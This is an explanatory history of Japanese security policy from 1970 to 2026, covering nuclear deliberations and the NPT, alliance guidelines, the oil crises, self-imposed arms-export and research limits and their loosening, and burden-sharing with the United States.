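Nakasone Yasuhiro became head of the Defense Agency in January 1970 and argued that Japan should take the main responsibility for its own defence and treat the American alliance as a supplement. His draft five-year plan would have more than doubled defence spending, to over 5 trillion yen. He did not want nuclear weapons or an end to the security treaty.

The Finance Ministry thought the plan too expensive, the opposition called it militarist, and many LDP politicians disliked it. Japan's neighbours were suspicious too. Zhou Enlai, China's prime minister, had declared in April 1970 that Japanese militarism had revived. The cabinet adopted a smaller plan in 1972. By then Nixon had visited Beijing, and better relations with China had weakened the argument for a larger army.

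### The nuclear option and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. The Cabinet Research Office, an intelligence office under the prime minister, was already commissioning studies of whether Japan should build one. A 1968 technical report found that Japan could make a few bombs without much difficulty or expense. But the plutonium would have come from a British-supplied reactor, so Japan would have had to reject the inspections it had accepted as part of the purchase. The report judged this damaging and unlikely. A second report, in 1970, advised against nuclear weapons on political grounds.

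Japanese diplomats were also considering nuclear weapons. In February 1969, Japanese officials met West German colleagues at Hakone, near Tokyo, and hinted that Japan might one day acquire them, according to West German papers described in the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan discussed with W. Germany in 1969 possibility of going nuclear* (2010). The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Decision To Ensure Nuclear-Arms Potential Revealed* describes a secret Foreign Ministry paper from the same year that recommended keeping the ability to make nuclear weapons whatever foreign pressure Japan faced. According to an American document held by the National Security Archive, Sato reportedly asked how long it would take to build a bomb.

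These papers show interest in the option but no decision to use it. The 1968 study did not examine the more practical route that an American study had identified, a reactor running on natural uranium that no inspection agreement covered. In September 1969 Foreign Minister Aichi Kiichi told Soviet Premier Aleksei Kosygin that Japan could build nuclear weapons but that its people were determined not to, according to The Japan Times' *Japan opted out of nukes in '69* (2007).

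Nixon may have been less opposed to a Japanese bomb than Sato was. The diplomat Richard Sneider later said that Nixon hinted to Sato in November 1969 that the United States would "understand" if Japan acquired nuclear weapons. According to Sneider, American officials then told the Japanese that they had misunderstood Nixon. This account depends on recollection, but Nixon raised the subject again in January 1972. Sato refused and asked Nixon to state publicly that Japan would rely on the American nuclear umbrella.

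Japan signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which would bar it from making or acquiring nuclear weapons, on 3 February 1970 but did not ratify it until 8 June 1976. Industry feared that inspectors would learn its trade secrets. Some members of the LDP's right wing wanted to keep a "free hand" to build a bomb, while the Communists said the treaty would subordinate Japan to the United States permanently. In 1973, according to The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008), Japan rejected an American proposal to promise ratification in a joint statement. Publicly, it blamed the slow pace of disarmament for the delay, but it mainly wanted to avoid a quarrel with the LDP's hawks.

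Takeda's *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime* uses Japanese records to show what the government wanted from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In December 1966, a year before Sato promised not to let nuclear weapons into Japan, the Foreign Ministry insisted that the treaty leave Japan free to admit American ones in an emergency. In a second paper that month, the ministry warned that a Japanese bomb would signal distrust of the American nuclear umbrella and weaken the alliance. In 1969 Shimoda Takezo, the ambassador in Washington, proposed using Japan's signature as a bargaining chip in the talks on Okinawa.

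Delaying ratification brought Japan some benefits. The International Atomic Energy Agency made significant concessions on inspections, and Foreign Minister Miyazawa went to Washington in April 1975 to get a fresh assurance of American nuclear protection, which the government used to persuade the LDP. Japan also needed American enriched uranium for its power stations. *The Smiling Buddha effect*, a study of American and Canadian policy after India's nuclear test of 1974, finds that the test strengthened supporters of the NPT in both countries and made them press harder for ratification. By ratifying, Japan gave up the legal right to build a bomb for as long as it stayed in the treaty, which made it more dependent on American nuclear protection.

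### The defence outline of 1976 and the guidelines of 1978

The National Defense Program Outline of October 1976 called for the SDF to be able to repel a "limited and small-scale" invasion by themselves. The United States would help against anything larger and deter nuclear attack. This abandoned Nakasone's order of priorities, since Japan could not expect to survive a major attack without the alliance.

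South Vietnam fell in 1975, and in 1977 President Carter announced that he would withdraw American ground troops from South Korea. Japanese officials worried that the United States was leaving Asia. In November 1978 Japan and the United States adopted their first Guidelines for Defense Cooperation, which allowed their forces to plan together how to respond to an attack on Japan. Japan's Self-Defense Forces (SDF) would defend Japanese territory and the surrounding waters and airspace, and the Americans would provide what the SDF lacked, including the power to strike an enemy's territory. The two governments also agreed to study how Japan might help American forces in a crisis elsewhere in the Far East.

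Closer ties reduced Japan's fear of abandonment but increased its risk of entrapment, as Snyder's theory predicts. Japan limited that risk by leaving the question of what help it would give outside Japan to later studies.

### Recognition of Beijing, September 1972

Nixon told Sato in January 1972 that he hoped Japan would not race the United States to Beijing. He was also trying to persuade the Chinese to accept the security treaty, and told them that the alliance gave the United States influence over Japan and kept Japan from returning to militarism. That argument helped Japan. By the summer Zhou no longer objected to the treaty, so Japan could recognise his government without giving up American protection.

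Tanaka Kakuei succeeded Sato in July and met Nixon in Hawaii at the start of September. Many large Japanese companies had already cut their ties with Taiwan to trade with the mainland. On 29 September, in Beijing, Tanaka recognised the communist government as China's only legal government, and China gave up its claim to war reparations.

Japan had to break diplomatic relations with Taiwan, though it kept trading there through an unofficial office. Washington had little reason to complain after surprising Japan the year before, but Kissinger resented Japan's speed. The United States did not recognise Beijing until January 1979, when it also set up an unofficial office in Taiwan.

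### Arab oil, November 1973

Japan imported more than 80 per cent of its oil from the Middle East. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers cut their output and threatened to withhold oil from unfriendly countries. Their ambassadors asked Japan to support the Arab side. On 14 November Kissinger came to Tokyo and urged Japan not to give way, because condemning Israel would hinder his peace talks.

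Four days later the producers exempted most of Western Europe, but not Japan, from their next cut. On 22 November Chief Cabinet Secretary Nikaido Susumu called on Israel to withdraw from all the territory it had occupied in 1967 and said that Japan might have to reconsider its policy towards Israel. The next day the State Department said it regretted the statement, according to a Reuters report in The World and Japan Database's *Washington's Comments on Japan's Policy during the Oil Crisis* (1973).

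In December Deputy Prime Minister Miki Takeo toured eight Middle Eastern countries with offers of economic aid, and on 25 December the producers declared Japan a "friendly" country. Japan lost some goodwill in the United States over the statement, but Washington did not punish the country. American Jewish leaders protested to the Japanese ambassador, who told them Japan was under "all possible pressure" to go further, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Jewish Leaders Meet with Japanese Envoy to Protest Against Policy Toward Israel*.

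The statement was less defiant of the United States than it looked. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Our position regarding the Middle East conflict* (1973), a paper by the officials most sympathetic to the Arabs, proposed a position close to that of Britain and France, two other American allies. These officials wanted oil, and the historian Kanda Yutaka, who translated the paper, notes that even they did not openly argue for independence from the United States. Ikegami (2014) argues in *Japanese Diplomacy during the First Oil Crisis* that Japan and the United States had settled their differences before 22 November, but that Japan had also widened the range of policies Washington would tolerate.

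### Southeast Asia and Vietnam

Southeast Asians had their own complaints about Japan. When Tanaka visited Thailand and Indonesia in January 1974, crowds protested against Japanese economic domination. In Manila in August 1977, Prime Minister Fukuda Takeo made three promises, which became known as the Fukuda Doctrine:

- Japan would not become a military power.
- It would build relations of trust with Southeast Asian countries, "heart to heart".
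- It would cooperate as an equal partner with the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and encourage good relations between them and the communist countries of Indochina.

The first two points suited Washington, which wanted Japan to spend more on aid as American forces left the region. Fukuda offered $1 billion for ASEAN industrial projects, and his government planned to double its foreign aid in three years. The third point went further than American policy, because it included Vietnam, which the United States did not recognise and would not trade with.

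Japan opened relations with North Vietnam in September 1973 and gave aid to the reunited country after the war. It hoped that Vietnam would use the money to buy goods from its neighbours and become less dependent on the Soviet Union. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, and Japan froze its aid the following year. Japan also continued to recognise the government that Vietnam had overthrown, as China and the ASEAN countries did. The United States had never recognised that government, but voted for it to keep Cambodia's seat in the United Nations. Japan lost most of its influence in Hanoi because of these decisions. It made them partly because of American pressure, but also because continuing the aid would have offended the ASEAN governments Fukuda had courted.

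### Iranian oil, 1979–80

In November 1979 Iranian militants took the staff of the American embassy in Tehran hostage, and Carter stopped American purchases of Iranian oil. Japanese companies then bought much of that oil on the open market at high prices. In December Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Foreign Minister Okita Saburo that Japan had been insensitive, and the Japanese government told the companies to buy no more than they had before the crisis.

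Iran raised its oil price in April 1980. Japanese companies refused to pay, with their government's support, and Iran cut off supplies that had met about a tenth of Japan's oil needs. Japan then joined the European Community in limited economic sanctions, but it kept its embassy in Tehran and its stake in a large petrochemical project. The cutoff hurt Japan, though it had more oil in storage than in 1973 and could buy elsewhere.

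### How much autonomy this was

Japan had the most room to differ from the United States on trade and energy, and on recognising governments once Washington had begun to change its own position. It did not restrict US bases during the Vietnam War or challenge the nuclear umbrella after Nixon's China announcement. Some LDP leaders wanted more diplomatic options. Hori Shigeru, the party's secretary-general, wrote in December 1971 that the world had "ceased to revolve around an American axis" and that Japan was an Asian nation, although he still called friendship with the United States vital.

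The case for real autonomy rests mainly on China and the Arab statement. Japan recognised Beijing more than six years before the United States did, and in 1973 it publicly took a position that Kissinger had asked it to avoid. The United States did not retaliate for either decision. Ikegami's finding that Japan widened the limits of what the United States would tolerate also suggests that those limits were negotiable.

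The opposing view, that Japan moved only as far as the United States would allow, fits the record better. Nixon's visit to Beijing made it safe for Japan to recognise the People's Republic, the Europeans had criticised Israel first, and Japan retreated over Iran once Washington objected strongly. In 1973, however, Japan acted because it thought it could not do without Arab oil. Washington accepted the result, but Japan might have gone ahead over American objections if its oil supply had depended on doing so. The decade offers no similar example involving the bases, where the United States would have had much more to lose.

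Japan's military ties with the United States remained difficult to discuss in Japan even as they grew closer. In May 1981 Prime Minister Suzuki Zenko and President Reagan issued the first joint communiqué to call the relationship an "alliance". Suzuki told critics at home that the word had no military meaning, and his foreign minister, Ito Masayoshi, resigned in the dispute that followed.

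## Limits Japan set on its own military technology

In 1981, when Suzuki denied that the alliance had a military meaning, Japan refused to sell weapons to any country, including the United States. It had also closed its space programme to the military, and its main scientific body had told researchers to stay out of military work. Japan set all these limits itself, mostly as statements of policy, so later governments could loosen them without amending the constitution.

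### The arms-export principles of 1967 and 1976

In April 1967 Prime Minister Sato told the Diet that Japan would not export arms to communist countries, to countries under a United Nations arms embargo, or to countries involved in international conflicts or likely to be. Sato was responding to Socialist objections to Japan's logistical support for American forces in Vietnam, according to Kubota (2008) in *Japan's New Strategy as an Arms Exporter*. In February 1976 Prime Minister Miki Takeo extended the policy to every other destination. According to a paper for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Miki used the verb *tsutsushimu*, to practise restraint, which is softer than a ban. In practice, though, his government stopped almost all arms exports.

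Neither statement was a law, so the trade ministry enforced them through the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Law, which required a licence for any arms export. In 1981, after a steel company sent unfinished gun barrels to South Korea without a licence, both houses of the Diet passed resolutions calling for stricter control.

The narrow definition of "arms" left Japanese industry considerable freedom to export. According to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs document *Japan's Policies on the Control of Arms Exports*, the term covered only goods that armed forces use directly in combat and parts designed specially for them. Officials judged an item by its shape and technical features, regardless of the buyer. The definition excluded dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, so a company could sell electronic components that ended up in a foreign missile. The principles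 also did not stop Japan from making weapons for its own forces.

### Space and the universities

In May 1969 the lower house resolved that Japan should develop and use space only for peaceful purposes. The resolution was not legally binding, but the law that created Japan's space agency that year contained the same limit. Japan's government took "peaceful" to mean non-military, rather than non-aggressive as the United States did, so the Self-Defense Forces (SDF) could not have their own satellites. From 1985 the government let the SDF use types of satellite already in general civilian use. After North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, the government relied on the same reasoning to build reconnaissance satellites, which it put under the cabinet's control.

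The civilian space programme still gave Japan technology with military value, since satellite launchers have much in common with long-range missiles. University of Tokyo engineers put a satellite in orbit in 1970 with their own solid-fuel rocket. For larger rockets, Japan licensed the American Delta design under an agreement of July 1969, on condition that it use the technology peacefully and not pass it to other countries without American consent. These conditions made it hard to sell launches to foreign customers until 1994, when Japan first flew a large rocket built entirely with its own technology.

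The Science Council of Japan, founded by the state in 1949 to represent the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that scientists would never do research for the purpose of war. It repeated the pledge in 1967, after news that the US Army had paid for research at Japanese universities. In its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017), the council attributed both declarations to remorse for scientists' part in the war effort and fear that it might happen again. The council's statements have no legal force, as The Japan Times noted in 2017. They influenced universities but had little effect on the companies that designed Japan's weapons.

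### Licensed production and "spin-on"

Those companies learned much of their trade by building American aircraft. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries assembled 300 F-86 fighters from 1956, at first largely from American parts, and later built F-104s, F-4s and F-15s under licence. Kawasaki did the same with American patrol aircraft. The planes cost more than ones bought from American factories, but Japanese engineers learned to make and repair them. The United States withheld the most sensitive technology. For example, Japan had to develop a substitute for the F-15's electronic warfare system.

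Japan also drew military technology from civilian industry. Americans were used to "spin-off", in which military research produces civilian goods. In *Rich Nation, Strong Army* (1994), the political scientist Richard Samuels argued that Japan had more "spin-on", in which companies develop a technology for civilian customers, make it cheap and reliable through mass production, and then adapt it for weapons. Japanese companies used carbon fibre in golf clubs and fishing rods before they used it in fighter wings. Their experience with semiconductors for consumer electronics helped them build advanced radars.

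According to Samuels, Japanese officials held a belief, dating from the nineteenth century, that Japan was unsafe as long as it depended on foreign technology. They therefore paid extra for domestic production, spread the knowledge among several companies and kept those companies in business. Companies often did military and civilian work in the same factory. This let Japan keep a technical base for weapons while spending only about 1 per cent of its national output on defence. Spin-on, the use of civilian technology in weapons, worked less well for jet engines and for combining thousands of parts into a combat aircraft, because civilian work had given Japanese companies little practice at either.

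### The FS-X dispute, 1987–89

Japan tried to close that gap with the FS-X, a fighter to replace its ageing F-1s. In the mid-1980s the Defense Agency's engineers thought Japanese industry could build all of it except the engine. The Pentagon wanted Japan to buy or adapt an American plane, which would work more easily with American forces and bring some money back to the United States while it ran large trade deficits with Japan. Japan's position weakened further in 1987, when it emerged that a Toshiba subsidiary had illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools useful for making quieter submarine propellers. That October Japan agreed to base the FS-X on the American F-16.

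A November 1988 agreement made Mitsubishi the leader of the FS-X fighter project, with General Dynamics, the F-16's maker, as its main American partner. Japan would pay for the development. Members of Congress and officials in the Commerce Department then objected that the United States was helping a competitor to build an aircraft industry. President George H. W. Bush reopened the terms, and in April 1989 Japan agreed to give American companies about 40 per cent of the production work. The United States also withheld the source code for the F-16's flight-control computer. Congress voted for further restrictions, which Bush vetoed.

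Japanese engineers wrote their own flight-control software and supplied the radar and the carbon-fibre wing. Japan had to give the United States improvements derived from the F-16 free of charge. The plane, renamed the F-2, entered service in 2000. Development had cost about twice the original estimate. Japan had earlier planned to buy about 130 aircraft, but it bought 94 production aircraft at roughly 12 billion yen each.

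Japan could choose how to improve an American fighter but could not easily insist on building its own. Any design would have needed a foreign engine, most likely an American one that Washington could refuse to license. Japan was also relying on the United States to defend it while the two governments argued. An all-Japanese fighter might have cost even more than the F-2, whose problems were not all caused by the United States.

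### Loosening the export rules, 1983–2024

The United States was the first country exempted from the arms-export principles. In January 1983 Nakasone's government decided to let Japanese companies transfer military technology to the United States, and the two governments set the terms in notes that November. The exemption covered technology but generally not finished weapons. Without it, Mitsubishi could not have shared the FS-X's wing and radar technology with American companies.

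The LDP, its partner Komeito and the opposition Democrats all supported the Basic Space Law of May 2008, which made national security one of the aims of space policy. The law replaced the rule limiting space to non-military uses with one that allowed defensive uses in keeping with the constitution. The SDF first got their own communications satellite in 2017.

Japanese governments kept adding exceptions to the export ban, including one for missile defence work with the United States in 2004 and a broad one for joint weapons development in 2011. According to Sato's *From the "Three Principles of Arms Exports"* (2014), ending the ban had become a bipartisan aim. In April 2014 Abe's government replaced it with the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology. Japan could now export arms if this contributed to peace or to its own security and the buyer agreed in principle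 not to pass them on without Japanese consent.

The new principles still barred sales to a "country party to a conflict", but defined this as a country against which the UN Security Council was taking measures after an armed attack, a definition that covers very few wars. The main limit came from the guidelines, which generally confined exports of finished equipment to five uses: rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. Joint development was a separate route, and in 2016 Japan hoped to use it to build submarines for Australia, but Australia chose a French design. WorldECR, a trade-control journal, noted that the deal would have been Japan's first major defence export to anyone but the United States in four decades.

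In December 2023 Prime Minister Kishida Fumio's government allowed Japan to export complete weapons made under a foreign licence to the country the licence came from, and approved the export of Patriot missiles to the United States the same day. In March 2024 the cabinet agreed to allow exports of a new fighter that Japan is developing with Britain and Italy. Japanese officials had wanted partners who would leave them free to modify the plane, partly because of their experience with the F-2. But Britain and Italy expected to sell it abroad to spread the cost, and a Japanese veto on sales would have made Japan an awkward partner.

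### The rules in late 2026

On 21 April 2026 Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae's government abolished the five categories. Japan may now sell destroyers, missiles and other lethal weapons to the 17 countries that have agreed to protect secret information about Japanese equipment, according to Qazinform's *Japan eases arms export rules to enable weapons sales*, which cites Kyodo. Non-lethal equipment such as radar can be exported to more countries. The guidelines in principle forbid selling weapons to a country where fighting is under way, but allow exceptions for Japan's own security needs. The National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers, decides on weapons sales and tells the Diet afterwards, though exports of the new fighter still need cabinet approval.

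By November the government was planning another revision, alongside the three security documents due by the end of the year. Kommersant's *Kyodo* (2026) and Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), both relaying Japanese reports, described plans to delete the preamble's commitments to observe the three non-nuclear principles and not to become a military power that threatens others. The government also wanted to add provisions on production capacity and on developing weapons with exports in mind. An unnamed official told the *Asahi* that the preamble dated from the coalition with Komeito, which had been cautious about arms exports. Some members of the ruling party had doubts about the change.

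### The defence ministry's research fund

The restraint on universities lasted longer than the export ban. In 2015 the defence ministry began funding basic research outside its own laboratories. Asonuma Tsuyoshi, an official at its procurement agency, said that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring and that the ministry wanted to bring promising dual-use work into defence. The table's budget and application figures come from the agency's guide for applicants (2026), except the 2026 applications, which come from Vesti, citing the *South China Morning Post*, and An ninh Thủ đô's *Đại học Nhật Bản đổ xô xin tài trợ quốc phòng*, citing The Japan Times. The 2026 budget is a draft figure.

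| Fiscal year | Budget (billion yen) | Applications from universities and colleges | All applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 109 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 44 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 104 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 73 |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 101 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 120 |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 12 | 91 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 102 |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 | 119 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 203 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 340 |
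| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 560 |

In March 2017, just before the first large budget took effect, the Science Council affirmed its two earlier pledges. It objected that the ministry was using the fund to look for results useful in future weapons and that ministry officials, not outside experts, supervised the projects. It asked each university to screen proposals on technical and ethical grounds, but did not tell universities to refuse the money.

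The agency's current rules address part of this criticism. Outside academics choose the projects without considering their military usefulness, and researchers may publish their results. An adviser from the agency still monitors each project but is not allowed to change its plan against the researcher's wishes.

The council began to soften its position in 2022, when it accepted that civilian and military technology could not be neatly separated. By then it was in conflict with the government over Prime Minister Suga Yoshihide's unprecedented refusal in 2020 to appoint six of its 105 nominees. A law passed in June 2025 changed the council from a state organisation into a special public corporation, effective 1 October 2026.

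The change loosened the government's control over the council's membership but tightened its oversight. The council now chooses its own members, whom the prime minister used to appoint, and their number is rising from 210 to 250, according to the Science Council of Japan's *2026年10月以降の日本学術会議の概要*, an outline of the new structure. But the prime minister appoints the council's auditors and the committee that evaluates it, according to Jiji Press' *Kato Elected Science Council Head on Shift to Public Corporation*. Six former presidents of the council had called on the government to protect its independence (Japan Press, 2025). The new council can still criticise military research, though it has more reason to worry about how the government will respond.

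The government also wants more permanent ties with universities. A July 2026 strategy calls for secure research bases away from campuses by fiscal 2030, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech*. A columnist for Toyo Keizai Online doubted that closed sites inside an otherwise open research system would benefit Japanese science.

### Pacifism, entrapment or commercial interest

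Academics kept to the limits even when it meant forgoing research money, which suggests that their pacifism was sincere. The budget of the Defense Ministry's research fund grew eighteenfold in 2017, yet university applications kept falling, to nine in 2019. Applications then rose more than tenfold between 2022 and 2025, while the budget grew by only about an eighth. This suggests that attitudes had changed, although a shortage of other research money may have contributed. Pacifism explains government policy less well, since the cabinets that restricted arms exports also paid Mitsubishi to build fighters.

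The 1967 principles on arms exports probably did more to calm the opposition at home than to keep Japan out of American wars, though they did help it stay out of other countries' conflicts. They followed complaints about Vietnam, which is consistent with a government trying to avoid being drawn into war. But such a government should have been most careful about supplying the United States, whose wars Japan was most likely to be drawn into. Japanese companies continued to repair American military equipment, and the first exemption from the export ban went to the United States.

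If commercial interest shaped Japan's limits, the rules should have exempted profitable civilian goods and been loosened when they became expensive to keep. The exemption for dual-use goods and the later loosening both fit this explanation well. The *Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026), issued by Japan's National Security Council, cites the rising cost of weapons and the need to maintain domestic production. The 1976 ban is harder to explain by commercial interest, because it limited arms makers to one customer and made every weapon more expensive. But arms were well under 1 per cent of Japan's industrial output, and even the largest arms makers earned most of their money from other products, so business had little reason to fight the ban.

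Most likely, pacifist opinion created the limits and industry accepted them because they cost it little. That changed as advanced weapons became too expensive for Japan to develop alone. Public opinion shifted less than policy did. In a Jiji poll in March 2026, a month before the government opened the way to exports of lethal weapons, nearly half of respondents opposed them.

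## Burden-sharing and the charge of free-riding

Japan's limits on its own forces also kept its defence budget small. From the 1960s, American critics accused Japan of free-riding, meaning that it enjoyed protection the United States paid for while contributing less than its share.

### Why a smaller ally pays less

The standard explanation of free-riding comes from *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), which Olson and Zeckhauser wrote about NATO as consultants to the research institute RAND. The paper treats deterrence as a public good within an alliance, because once one ally has paid for it, the others benefit at little or no extra cost. Each government therefore weighs the cost of more defence against the benefit to its own country and ignores the benefit to its allies.

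An example with invented numbers shows the result. Let Q be the total that the United States and Japan spend on shared defence, and suppose that one more dollar of it is worth 100/Q dollars to the United States and 20/Q to Japan. The United States spends until an extra dollar is worth a dollar to it, at Q = 100. Japan would have spent 20 on its own, but with 100 already in place, an extra dollar is worth only 20 cents to it, so it spends nothing. An extra dollar is worth 120/Q to the two countries together, so they would do best at Q = 120. The larger ally therefore pays for all the shared defence, and the total is still 20 below the best level for the alliance.

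Real alliances are less lopsided, because a country that gets free defence is in effect richer and may spend some of the gain on its own forces. Among 14 NATO members in 1964, Olson and Zeckhauser found a correlation of 0.49 between a country's rank by size of economy and its rank by share of national product spent on defence. The United States spent 9.0 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent, though Turkey, with a small and poor economy, spent 5.8 per cent.

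Olson and Zeckhauser's "An Economic Theory of Alliances" (1966) concluded that appeals to fairness would mostly breed resentment. It also argued that the smaller ally usually had the stronger bargaining position, because the larger one valued the common defence too much to threaten credibly to withdraw.

Japan's low defense spending fits the theory, but the theory leaves out much of what Japan and the United States exchanged. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that countries that trade away sites for military bases need not be producing a public good, and the 1960 treaty was partly a trade of bases for protection. They also acknowledged that an ally can contribute through policy concessions, as Yoshida did with his letter on China.

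Protection is also easier to withhold in a bilateral alliance. NATO could hardly defend Germany without also protecting Belgium, but the United States could move its troops out of Japan, though it would lose its bases there. Article 9, hostile voters and wary neighbours also limited Japan's forces, so Japan was less free to choose its defence budget than the model assumes.

### The 1 per cent ceiling

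Japan spent much less of its income on defence than either the United States or West Germany, another defeated country under American protection. The table gives Japan's initial defence budgets as a share of national product, with rounded figures for the other two countries.

| Year | Japan (%) | United States (%) | West Germany (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.2 | 9 | 4 |
| 1970 | 0.8 | 8 | 3 |
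| 1980 | 0.9 | 5 | 3 |
| 1990 | 1.0 | 5 | 3 |

Japan's defence spending fell as a share of gross national product in the 1960s because the economy grew faster than the defence budget, which rose almost every year. On 5 November 1976, a week after adopting the defence outline, Miki's cabinet decided that annual spending should not exceed 1 per cent of gross national product "for the time being". The ceiling reassured the opposition and did not restrict the forces' budget at first, because spending had been below 1 per cent since 1967.

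The ceiling on defence spending of 1 per cent of GNP began to matter in the 1980s, when growth was slower and the United States was asking Japan to spend more. Nakasone's government exceeded it in the budget for fiscal 1987, which put defence spending at 1.004 per cent. In January 1987 the cabinet replaced the annual limit with a five-year total of ¥18.4 trillion. But the share peaked at 1.013 per cent in 1988 and was back under 1 per cent by 1990, and governments kept to the old limit out of habit long after it was dropped.

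The comparison with West Germany somewhat exaggerates Japan's free-riding. Japan left military pensions out of its defence budget, while NATO members counted them. Including them would have raised Japan's share to perhaps 1.5 per cent. West Germany also had Soviet armies on its border, whereas an invader of Japan had to cross the sea. Once that danger had gone, Germany cut its spending to about 1.5 per cent by 2000.

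### Host-nation support

Japan also paid part of the cost of American forces on its soil. Ono Keiji (2026), an economist at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, writes that the occupation took 30 per cent of the government's main budget in 1947, or about 5 per cent of national product. After independence Japan kept paying a share until 1960, when the United States gave up the payments in return for stronger Japanese forces.

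Under the status of forces agreement of 1960, Japan provided land and facilities free of charge, and the United States paid to maintain its troops. In the 1970s the rising yen made Japanese base workers more expensive in dollars, and Washington asked for help. Nozoe's *「思いやり予算」と日米関係1977－1978年* (2014) reports that Japan contributed ¥6.2 billion towards labour costs in fiscal 1978 and a total of ¥28 billion the next year, half of it for buildings. The defence chief, Kanemaru Shin, told the Diet that Japan could show some *omoiyari*, or sympathy, and the payments became known as the "sympathy budget".

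Under a series of special agreements starting in 1987, Japan took on costs that the 1960 agreement had assigned to the United States, including basic wages, utilities and the relocation of training. Japan's Ministry of Defense publishes the yearly totals, given here in billions of yen. Each column is labeled with the last digit of the fiscal year.

| Decade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
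|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 6 | 28 |
| 1980s | 37 | 44 | 52 | 61 | 69 | 81 | 82 | 110 | 120 | 142 |
| 1990s | 168 | 178 | 198 | 229 | 250 | 271 | 274 | 274 | 254 | 276 |
| 2000s | 276 | 257 | 250 | 246 | 244 | 238 | 233 | 217 | 208 | 193 |
| 2010s | 188 | 186 | 187 | 186 | 185 | 190 | 192 | 195 | 197 | 197 |
| 2020s | 199 | 202 | 206 | 211 | 212 | 227 | 219 | – | – | – |

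The sums total about ¥8.9 trillion. By paying for wages and electricity, Japan made it cheaper for the United States to keep troops in Japan, which gave the Japanese some protection against being abandoned by their ally.

Japanese officials have thought in similar terms. In December 2021 the business newspaper SankeiBiz described the utility payments as partly a "price" for relying on American defence. Japan asked to pay less because the security laws of 2015 had given the SDF a larger role. The United States agreed to halve the payments, which fell from ¥23.4 billion in fiscal 2023 to ¥13.3 billion in 2025. In return Japan spent more on facilities and training equipment, so the total still rose.

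### The Gulf War payment

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Japan got about 70 per cent of its oil from the Middle East. Prime Minister Kaifu Toshiki's government pledged $4 billion within two months, half for the American-led coalition and half for neighbouring countries that the crisis had hurt. It added $9 billion after the fighting began in January 1991 and temporarily raised taxes on companies and oil to help pay for it. The Pentagon put the total cost of the war at $61 billion.

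Japan received little credit for the roughly $13 billion it contributed to the Gulf War coalition. It paid in instalments, each after American pressure, which made it look reluctant. A bill to send SDF members in a non-combat role had failed in the Diet in November 1990, so Japan risked no lives for oil it needed more than the United States did. Kuwait left Japan off the list of countries it thanked in American newspapers after its liberation.

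The payment kept Japan out of the war, as its voters wanted. But while money could reduce the cost to American taxpayers, it could not replace American soldiers, and many Japanese politicians decided that it would never be enough. Japan sent minesweepers to the Gulf in April 1991, after the fighting had ended, and in 1992 the Diet allowed the SDF to join United Nations peacekeeping missions.

### Bases as payment in kind

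Japan's defenders reply that the critics count only money and ignore the bases. *Burden Sharing* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, gives this argument some support. Japan hosts about 55,000 American troops, more than any other foreign country. Embassy officials told the auditors that American forces in Japan and South Korea help the United States project power across the region and deter China, Russia and North Korea. Nine outside experts largely agreed that the United States benefits.

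American bases place burdens on local communities that defence budgets don't show. In Fussa, a city in western Tokyo, Yokota air base covers 32.6 per cent of the land. The city government says the base seriously hinders its planning. The city cannot collect local taxes from the American forces there, but the national government has paid grants since 1957 to make up for the lost revenue. Okinawa bears a much heavier burden, so most of Japan has arguably free-ridden on Okinawa as well as on the United States.

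Some of what Japan spends on the bases stays in the country. The economist Kawase Mitsuyoshi cites the American scholar Kent Calder, who called Japan's approach "compensation politics" because most of the money reaches Japanese builders, base workers, power companies and landowners. This makes the payments easier to defend at home. It also means they cost the economy less than they cost the budget, although the land and labour could have produced something else.

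### What the estimates count

Estimates of Japan's share vary widely because they count different things. The last row below is from a 2012 book by Takeda Yasuhiro and Muto Isao of Japan's National Defense Academy, who tried to estimate what ending the alliance would cost.

| Estimate | Result | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, for 2002 | Japan paid $4.4 billion, or 74.5% of the cost of stationing American forces | Free rent and waived taxes, as part of Japan's share |
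| GAO, for 2016–19 | Japan paid $12.6 billion and the United States $20.9 billion | American troops' pay, but no free rent, waived taxes or visiting forces |
| Ono, for fiscal 2025 | Japan budgeted ¥887 billion | Host-nation support, rent, local grants, moving bases and a notional rent on state land |
| Takeda and Muto, 2012 | Defending itself alone would cost Japan ¥24 trillion to ¥25.5 trillion | ¥4.2 trillion of military equipment, with economic losses making up the rest |

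Japanese officials often cite the Defense Department's figure that Japan pays 75 per cent of the cost of hosting American forces, as CBS News' *Japan approves 5 years more funding for U.S. military presence* noted in 2022. That would leave the United States paying only about $1.5 billion a year, which is too little to include the pay of so many troops. GAO's figures include their pay and put the American share at 62 per cent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Pays Most of Shared Defense Costs with Japan, South Korea*.

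Which measure is better depends on what the United States would do with the troops if they left Japan. If it kept them in service at home, it would still have to pay them and would lose Japan's contribution, so the Defense Department's figure is closer to the true division of costs. If it disbanded them, GAO's figure is closer.

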